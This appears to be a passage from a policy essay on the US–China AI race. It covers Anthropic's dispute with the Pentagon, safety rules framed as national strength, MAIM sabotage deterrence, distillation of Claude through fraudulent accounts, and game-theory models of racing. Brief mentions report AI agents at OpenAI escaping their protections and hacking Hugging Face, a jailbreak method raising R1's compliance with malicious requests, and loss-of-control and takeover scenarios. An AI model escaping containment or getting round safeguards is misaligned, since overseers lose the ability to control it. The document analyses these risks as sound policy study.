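| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

If China is certain to go ahead, building first is better in every case, even with a 90% chance of losing control. Someone who thinks China might well hold back, or that Chinese control would be bad but tolerable, should usually choose not to build. The calculation assumes that racing does not raise the risk of losing control. If a Chinese project working alone would have a 10% chance of losing control, and v is 0.9, then racing is worse than letting China go first if it pushes that risk above 19%.

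So the dispute depends heavily on what China would do. A commenter, Akash, thought nobody had shown that China would refuse to cooperate, and asked Tegmark what he would recommend if it did refuse. Tegmark replied that China, like the United States, would hold back out of self-interest once its leaders understood the danger, but he did not say what to do if they never understood it.

Noosphere89, another commenter, thought the disagreement was about which catastrophe is more likely. He guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe much lower. A third commenter explained how the two sides could differ so much. A permanent dictatorship requires people to keep control of AI, so its probability is the chance that they keep control multiplied by the chance of dictatorship if they do. If two people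 both put the second chance at 60%, but one puts the chance of keeping control at 90% and the other at 20%, their estimates for dictatorship are 54% and 12%, and they can disagree about which danger is greater.

Tegmark answered that even someone who feared dictatorship much more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that the United States and China could keep improving controllable AI, and that each would deter the other from attempting conquest.

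Noosphere89 also thought control was achievable. He proposed training models on large amounts of synthetic data illustrating human values before the models became capable enough to deceive their trainers, and argued that only one of many methods has to work. Tegmark objected that the plan offered no proofs and no numerical limits on risk. Noosphere89 replied that several imperfect layers of protection could be enough. The events of 2026 do not settle this disagreement, but agents at OpenAI escaped the protections around them despite being much weaker than a country of geniuses.

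A serious weakness of Tegmark's own proposal is that it tells companies to build tool AI without settling which systems qualify. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control, which might or might not include a general-purpose assistant. Other commenters doubted that a ban would hold as better algorithms and hardware let smaller data centers, and eventually home computers, train dangerous systems. These are good reasons to doubt that his plan would work, but an uncontrolled AGI would still not obey the country that built it.

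### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Even if an AI system does what people tell it, someone in particular must have authority over it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government quarreled over who that should be.

Anthropic's models had been in use at American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

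On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, though he began by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to that defense, but that current models were too unreliable to power them and that the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment trained soldiers show every day. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government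 can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

These are Anthropic's arguments about China, applied to the United States. In either country, automated surveillance needs fewer human enforcers, and a weapon that selects its own targets doesn't depend on a soldier who might refuse to fire.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then applied the supply-chain label. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that is right, Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was mostly about who could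 set them.

The government's side also has a democratic argument, because voters elected Trump and not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic itself wrote in *2028*, published while the case was in court, that responsibility for shaping AI should rest with "democratically elected governments".

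On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, noting that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law covers any developer able to manipulate how a product works, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. Lehane had warned that DeepSeek might alter its models on Beijing's orders, and the Pentagon now had a similar worry about an American company acting on its own principles.

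Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree.

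The case gives some support to the belief that democracies are safer owners of powerful AI. Anthropic could criticize its government in public, sue it and win in one of two courts, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing any of this to the Chinese Communist Party. But the two limits existed only in Anthropic's contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them, and the Pentagon could avoid them by changing suppliers. Amodei said this was because the law had not caught up with what AI can do. Congress could write the limits into law whether or not the United States is ahead of China.

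## Safety measures presented as national strength

Lehane argued that safety rules help China. Many safety advocates replied that some of the measures they wanted would strengthen the United States. For example, a company that protects its models from theft keeps them from both terrorists and the Chinese military. Advocates could recommend such a measure to officials who worried about China but had never thought about losing control of AI.

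### Anthropic's advice to the White House

Anthropic (2025) took this approach in its proposals for the AI Action Plan, which it sent to the White House on March 6. It began by supporting American "dominance and leadership" in AI. It expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It asked the government to test models for dangerous abilities, tighten export controls and help AI companies improve their security.

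Anthropic argued for testing partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released the month before, was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the user was obviously malicious. The company did not think R1 was capable enough to be a threat yet, but it wanted the government to be able to check later models quickly, both American and foreign.

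Anthropic wanted the US to ban exports of the H20 and increase the budget for enforcing export controls. It also objected to a provision of the AI Diffusion Rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to move a million chips, which is equivalent to about 590 orders of that size.

Other requests had little to do with safety. Anthropic wanted the United States to build 50 gigawatts of new power supply for AI by 2027, when it expected a single training run to need about five gigawatts. It argued on security grounds that companies short of power might move their models to authoritarian countries offering cheap energy, but more power also lets American companies develop AI faster.

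A reader on the LessWrong forum complained that Anthropic had left out accidents that involve no malicious user, which companies might have to prevent by changing what they build as well as testing it afterward. The security proposals come closest to addressing such accidents when they call for a study of how to keep control of "highly agentic models". The omission is understandable in a document written to appeal to people worried about China, because weapons tests show what an enemy could do with a model, while the risk of an accident is a reason for American companies to be more careful.

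### Theft, testing and tracking

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run. To prevent this, Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to warn AI companies about threats and to speed up security clearances for the companies' staff. It also wanted standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted while a chip is using them. Good security stops criminals from taking a dangerous model and removing its safeguards. It protects the American lead too, because a stolen model gives China the product of chips it is not allowed to buy. Anthropic warned that a single theft could seriously damage export controls.

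Some advocates add that making a data center hard for spies to enter also makes it hard for an AI to escape. This is only partly true, because a company can keep outsiders out well and still give its own AI agents too much access. The agents that escaped at OpenAI in July 2026 started on the inside.

Testing a model for weapons risks means finding out how much it would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic wanted government testers to have classified computers and staff who understand both AI and national security. The results can justify delaying a release or adding safeguards. The government can also use them to learn what rivals' models can do and which American models might be useful to its own military and spies. Anthropic asked for tests of "uses and misuses", so the same program could serve both safety and military purposes.

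Tests can also make Chinese models look bad. Anthropic later cited a government finding that one version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is a good reason to be wary of R1, but it doesn't show whether American companies can control their own most capable systems.

Chip tracking could work by having a chip answer a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China.

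Checking the location of chips could help with competition by showing officials when chips have been smuggled. It could also help with safety, because governments could use the same system to check an agreement to slow down AI development. They would need to know where the chips are before they could find out what they are being used for. Location checks would not catch a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where their owner says they are. Using the checks against China first could also make China less willing to accept them as part of an agreement.

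### What safety rules would cost

In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepted for the sake of argument that the two countries were in a race, and assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China. The main bills he considered, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and report any that could to the government.

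Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run safety tests, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chip tracking, which he expected advocates to request next. A 2% rise in training costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02).

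Alexander compared this with the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if the government also let companies sell advanced chips to China, about twice as much. He complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as David Sacks, said they were worried about China but supported the chip sales.

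The two sets of numbers are easier to compare when converted to time. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each further factor of 10 adds the same amount of lead, a fall in the ratio from A to B shortens the lead by log₁₀(A/B) × 12 to 24 months. The table applies this formula to his examples and adds a three-month halt. Its last two rows count only the chips added in 2026, so their effect on the total would build up gradually.

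| Change | Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 10 falls to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules double training costs | 10 falls to 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| American development halts for three months | Stays at 10 | 3 months |
| Smuggling continues | 31 falls to 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| The government also allows chip sales | 10 falls to about 2 | 8 to 17 months |

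Alexander's conclusion about testing and disclosure would hold even if his estimates were far off. He considered a case in which ten rules each added 10% to the cost of training. That would double the cost, but the ratio would still be 5, better than the ratio with chip sales.

The arithmetic does not cover rules that slow development, such as the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed in November 2026. Alexander counts a rule as an expense that a country with plenty of compute can easily absorb. A company that has to wait may still have all its chips and money, so the ratio does not change, but its rivals catch up by the length of the wait. Alexander admitted that the race could become a relevant objection if advocates won rules that substantially slowed American AI, especially once China had enough chips of its own.

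His conversion from compute to time also looks too generous. By his rule, the sixteenfold American advantage in training compute that the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 should give a lead of 14 to 29 months, but the actual lead is about 6.5 months. If a factor of 16 gives only 6.5 months, a 2% cost shortens the lead by less than two days, while a three-month halt still shortens it by three months, or almost half.

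The estimate of 16 also suggests that the worst projection did not come true. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, but ten months later the American advantage in training compute was still much larger than 2 to 1. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the sales mattered.

Alexander thought rules on using AI could do more harm than rules on building it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess each year whether the AI discriminated. A giant AI company can easily afford a fixed cost per training run, but a small business might give up on AI to avoid the paperwork. He expected China to compete by using slightly worse models in factories and drones, so slow adoption in the United States would be a serious disadvantage.

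He also argued that nobody knew whether safety rules would slow the United States relative to China. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models, and chip tracking would reduce smuggling. Chinese officials and researchers were also debating whether they were in a position to be careful, and American caution might help those who favored it. A small disaster could lead the government to overreact, so modest rules that prevented one might spare the industry much stricter ones.

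The first two points have the most support because the measures directly deny China models and chips. The other two depend on how people in Beijing and Washington would respond. All four give someone who only wants to win a reason to support safety measures, and Alexander said that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China". An advocate who thinks the race itself is the danger could accept his arithmetic but would disagree with that statement.

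### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a broader plan called "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The plan covers deterring rival states, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and strengthening the American economy and military.

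The part about terrorists includes three measures that Anthropic had also recommended: governments should know where advanced chips are, protect model weights and make sure AI systems have safeguards against misuse. The plan treats these as ways to control a weapon, much as governments control material for nuclear bombs. To be more competitive, the United States would adopt AI and drones in its military and make more AI chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off most of its supply.

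The argument about deterrence is more unusual. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might be able to disarm its rivals. The rivals would know this and could not rely on its promises to behave well, so they would try to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hoped the threat of sabotage would discourage states from trying to dominate the world with AI.

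*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states should concentrate their threats on "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. Recursion might let one country leap ahead, and people would be most likely to lose control of AI during it. The threats would be more stable if states agreed on a series of escalating responses, held regular talks and let each other inspect data centers.

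This argument makes the case for safety in terms of national security, and its limits apply to the United States as much as to China. Amodei hoped that a temporary American lead could become durable because AI would help build better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja quote that passage as evidence that AI companies are planning for such recursion. If they are right about how rivals would respond, an American attempt to create Amodei's unipolar world would invite an attack.

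The main objection, made by Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that states cannot see one another's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and be invisible from outside. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. Research is also spread over many companies, and a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond. A state might therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project, and closer spying could itself cause a crisis or help one side steal the other's methods.

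Poor information is dangerous because it can lead a government to attack a project that poses no threat. If an attack is sure to work, it looks worthwhile whenever the chance that a rival is about to gain control, multiplied by the harm if the rival succeeds, exceeds the harm from the conflict the attack would start. A government that considers a rival's control ten times as bad as the conflict will attack once that chance passes 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that were not about to gain control.

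Another critic, Wildeford, noted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier AI development, made a related critique in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which looks for a level of progress that states could both monitor and stop in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They thought recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also denied that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have said they might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested the exact threshold.

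"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that states may consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a plan for it. But its comparison with cyberattacks on power grids is weak, because people know when the power goes out. Companies are automating their research gradually and in private, so a rival might never see a clear moment when recursive self-improvement begins. Inspections would help a lot, but two governments willing to open their data centers to each other would already have much of what they need for a verified slowdown.

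The plan also partly conflicts with Anthropic's advice on security. Hendrycks and Khoja do not want states to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a step toward domination. Security against theft differs from protection against sabotage, but keeping Chinese spies out of a data center also prevents China from learning whether the work inside is a threat.

### Distillation, from no comment to accusations of theft

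Preventing unauthorized distillation was the last of these measures to become prominent. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In January 2025, Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. The next month he told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence. He treated distillation mainly as a technical problem, similar to those in cybersecurity. He suggested developing a statistical test to compare two models' outputs, since a distilled model tends to have the mannerisms of the original.

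A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

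DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which provides material for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers, which reinforcement learning requires, and write answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched senior Moonshot employees. DeepSeek, whose model had started the debate, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total, while MiniMax accounted for about 13 million.

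Anthropic argued that distillation lets Chinese companies recover some of the competitive advantage that chip controls take from them. It also raised a safety concern, that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against helping with weapons and cyberattacks.

The competitive reason is convincing, although the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved. The safety reason is weaker where a company publishes its model's weights, because users can then remove any safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. The greater danger is that the abilities spread. Stopping distillation would delay this, which helps only if people use the time to prepare.

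In May, Anthropic called Chinese companies' distillation of American models "systematic industrial espionage" and asked Congress to make clear that it was illegal. It also wanted American companies to be able to share information about attacks with each other and the government. By July it was warning that distillation was letting Chinese companies close the gap quickly, and it was calling for tighter chip controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Kimi K3 came out that month, and Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it had forced a year of unresolved policy arguments into the open at once.

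Members of Congress proposed several bills, including a bipartisan one in October that would have the federal standards agency write guidance on preventing distillation. One sponsor made an economic argument, that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supported another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on safety grounds. She started from the agents that hacked Hugging Face and argued that keeping new technology from foreign companies would give Americans more time to develop AI safely. This repeats the lead-time argument, and the bill would not require OpenAI to use that time to control its agents better.

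Laws and technical defenses may not stop distillation. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). But Chinese companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered this harder to prevent than direct attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms were helping to supply such training data. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models.

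### The charge of commercial interest

Stopping distillation protects American companies' sales as well as the American lead. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. It examined their use at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. A customer who runs a Chinese model for coding might otherwise pay Anthropic or OpenAI, and if its developer trained it partly on Claude's answers, Anthropic has helped to train a competitor.

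American companies' complaints about copying also expose them to charges of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. In 2025, Lehane asked for American companies to be free to train on copyrighted work, and in 2026 OpenAI complained to Congress that DeepSeek was "free-riding" on American models. The cases do differ, because the Chinese companies used fake accounts and broke terms of service, but writers whose books went into American models without permission might not find that difference very important.

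In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business. Amodei opposed the ban in a statement for Anthropic. He wrote that it "would protect US AI companies from competition" but would not stop criminals or the Chinese military from using the models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He supported chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's own.

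His opposition to the ban is good evidence that he was not simply asking for whatever would help Anthropic. But the company still had an interest in the measures he did support. He had told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's main competitors were companies with strong models, and that it mattered much less whether they published the weights. Chip controls and action against distillation make Chinese models weaker, so they could protect Anthropic's sales better than a ban on open weights.

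In the July statement, Amodei's primary concern was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States had. Misuse by criminals and terrorists came second, together with "serious alignment problems". He wrote that distillation could bring China within a few months of American models but never let it catch up. By his account, then, distillation alone cannot cause the outcome he fears most. It can only shorten the American lead, so the case for stopping it depends on what Americans would do with the extra months.

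People with different motives can support the same measure. The blogger siliconranch, who considers export controls a safety measure, admits that supporters of the controls include people hostile to China and people who want to protect American business. One way to judge the companies' motives is to consider how much each measure would burden them. Better security is expensive, though it also protects their most valuable property. Mandatory tests could delay a company's own releases and reveal embarrassing problems. Action against distillation places little burden on American companies and weakens their cheapest competitors, so the companies' warnings about distillation need more independent evidence than their support for testing does.

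## The objection that racing defeats its own purpose

Some safety advocates don't want to win the race with China, although Scott Alexander wrote that safety advocates do. They think a country that races to build the most powerful AI makes itself less safe, which should worry even a government that cares only about its own security.

### The Manhattan Trap

The most systematic version of this argument, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), came out a month before R1 and was named after the American program that built the atomic bomb. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research organization, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford left open how soon superintelligence will arrive and how hard it will be to control. They asked what else follows from two assumptions that anyone who wants to race for it seems to need. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to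 build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because the victim could strike back. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, an American project would threaten China's existence, and China might attack the data centers before the Americans finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. Katzke and Futerman saw this risk as a reason not to start the project. Hendrycks and his coauthors also expected sabotage, but they hoped to use the threat of it as a deterrent.

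They considered three reasons China might not attack a US project. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide the project, but the size of the data centers would make that very hard. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

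Even if the United States avoids a war, it could lose control of an AI strong enough to defeat its own army as well as those of other great powers. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Control is most likely to fail during such a jump, because methods that worked on weaker systems may not work on a much stronger one, and nobody has time to invent new ones.

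If the system does stay under control, whoever gives it orders could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman doubted that American democracy would survive this, especially if the government had built the system quickly and in secret. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was an early, mild conflict of this kind, over a model that lacked such power.

The step about war is the least certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing is dangerous. But they note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that sabotage might not work, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is plainly improving itself very fast.

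The argument also applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Amodei comes close to accepting them, since he has called for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance America had after the Soviet collapse. But Katzke and Futerman say the older American aim of staying ahead in technology generally need not involve a race for superintelligence. Someone could accept their whole argument and still support chip controls.

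Mateusz, who also wrote for Convergence Analysis, argued that if superintelligence were not decisive, a race could leave both countries worse off, heavily armed with AI and unable to defeat each other, as in the Cold War. He pointed out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents, and its advantage over China is much smaller. An AI system might be able to wreck civilization but not to subdue China without unacceptable losses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise thought that supporters of racing exaggerate what the winner would gain.

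### Two games with different endings

A supporter of racing can accept all these dangers and still argue that the race is unavoidable, because each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

The first table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers for a trust dilemma. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

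| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second table turns it into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

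If China races, the United States should race too in both games, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back. In the trust dilemma, it would get only 2 by racing, so an agreement to hold back can last. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would get 12 by racing, so it would break an agreement if it could.

Katzke and Futerman's own table has the 2s and 0s in the opposite order. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, their table describes a game in which cooperating is always better, so there is no dilemma. Their text makes clear that they meant the game shown here.

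A more serious problem is that they assumed the payoffs. A payoff of 2 for racing alone means that winning is nearly as bad as losing. That makes sense if the winner will probably face a war, a system it can't control or a dictatorship, but someone who expects to control superintelligence would choose a higher number. If p is the chance that China holds back and T is the payoff for racing alone, holding back is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth Tp + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p > 1/(11 − T), as long as T is below 10. If T is 2, the United States needs to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back. If T is 9, it needs to be 50% confident, and if T is 10 or more, no amount of confidence is enough.

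In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state concerned with its own survival would build. On these figures, it should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too, a far more demanding threshold than 11%. If racing also brought a separate 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 23.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), and abstaining would be the better choice. The case for restraint therefore depends on how large the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

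The payoffs also differ for citizens, leaders and companies. Restraint on both sides may be best for Chinese and American citizens while their leaders would prefer to win. Companies have commercial reasons to keep racing even if both governments want them to stop. And a government can support its companies with power plants, military contracts and chip policy while denying that it is racing, so the other side may never see a clear breach.

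In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which game applies. In their model, two states each choose either to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, they face a trust dilemma. If they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

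Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model's results do not all support their side. Roussel and colleagues admit that a pause currently looks stable only under limited conditions, though they expect those conditions to widen as more people come to fear losing control.

There may be no dilemma if the risk of disaster is low. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely in a given round earns 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player develops safely, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other does not. Before counting any risk of disaster, two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, earning 2 each instead of 1. It becomes better overall for both to develop safely only when the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. By analogy, leaders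 who put the risk at a few percent would not want a treaty even if they trusted the other side completely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to AGI, offers the strongest theoretical reply to Katzke and Futerman. In the model, if a catastrophe would hit every country equally, whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect any country's decision to race. Suppose China will build AGI whatever happens, with a 60% chance of disaster. An American project that got there first at the same risk would have a 40% chance of ending in American control, while staying out would have none. Making the disaster ten times worse wouldn't change the decision, because the United States would face the same risk of it either way. Like the similar reply to Tegmark, this one fails if racing raises the risk or if China would hold back.

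### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 about the language of racing. In 2025, after DeepSeek, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that its leaders had not made it a national target. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race to AGI was among American companies, which used the idea of a Chinese race to justify their own.

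Official documents mostly support them. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI across industries. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a single decisive invention.

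Spending figures support the same conclusion. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

But a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less on data centers whatever it wants to build. DeepSeek's founder said his problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. Low spending is therefore weak evidence of low ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has published a roadmap to superintelligence.

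Analysts at CSET also write that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". The state funds large language models like DeepSeek's, AI modeled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to AGI. If so, China could be pursuing AGI seriously without building anything as large as the biggest American data centers.

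Later events have also weakened some of the evidence. Transformer noted in spring 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project on the American model would require. That June, the government's draft plan for a national grid of AI data centers became known. Such a grid could serve ordinary businesses, which is the aim of AI+, but it would also make a large state project easier.

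Chinese companies are certainly racing to build the most capable models they can, and they have stayed about half a year behind the Americans. But there is little sign that the Chinese government has decided to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says that people and companies associated with the United States "almost entirely constructed" the story that it has done so. Without a Chinese Manhattan Project, an American one would have no rival program to beat. Chinese companies could still build a dangerous system a few months after American companies do, without any order from Beijing.

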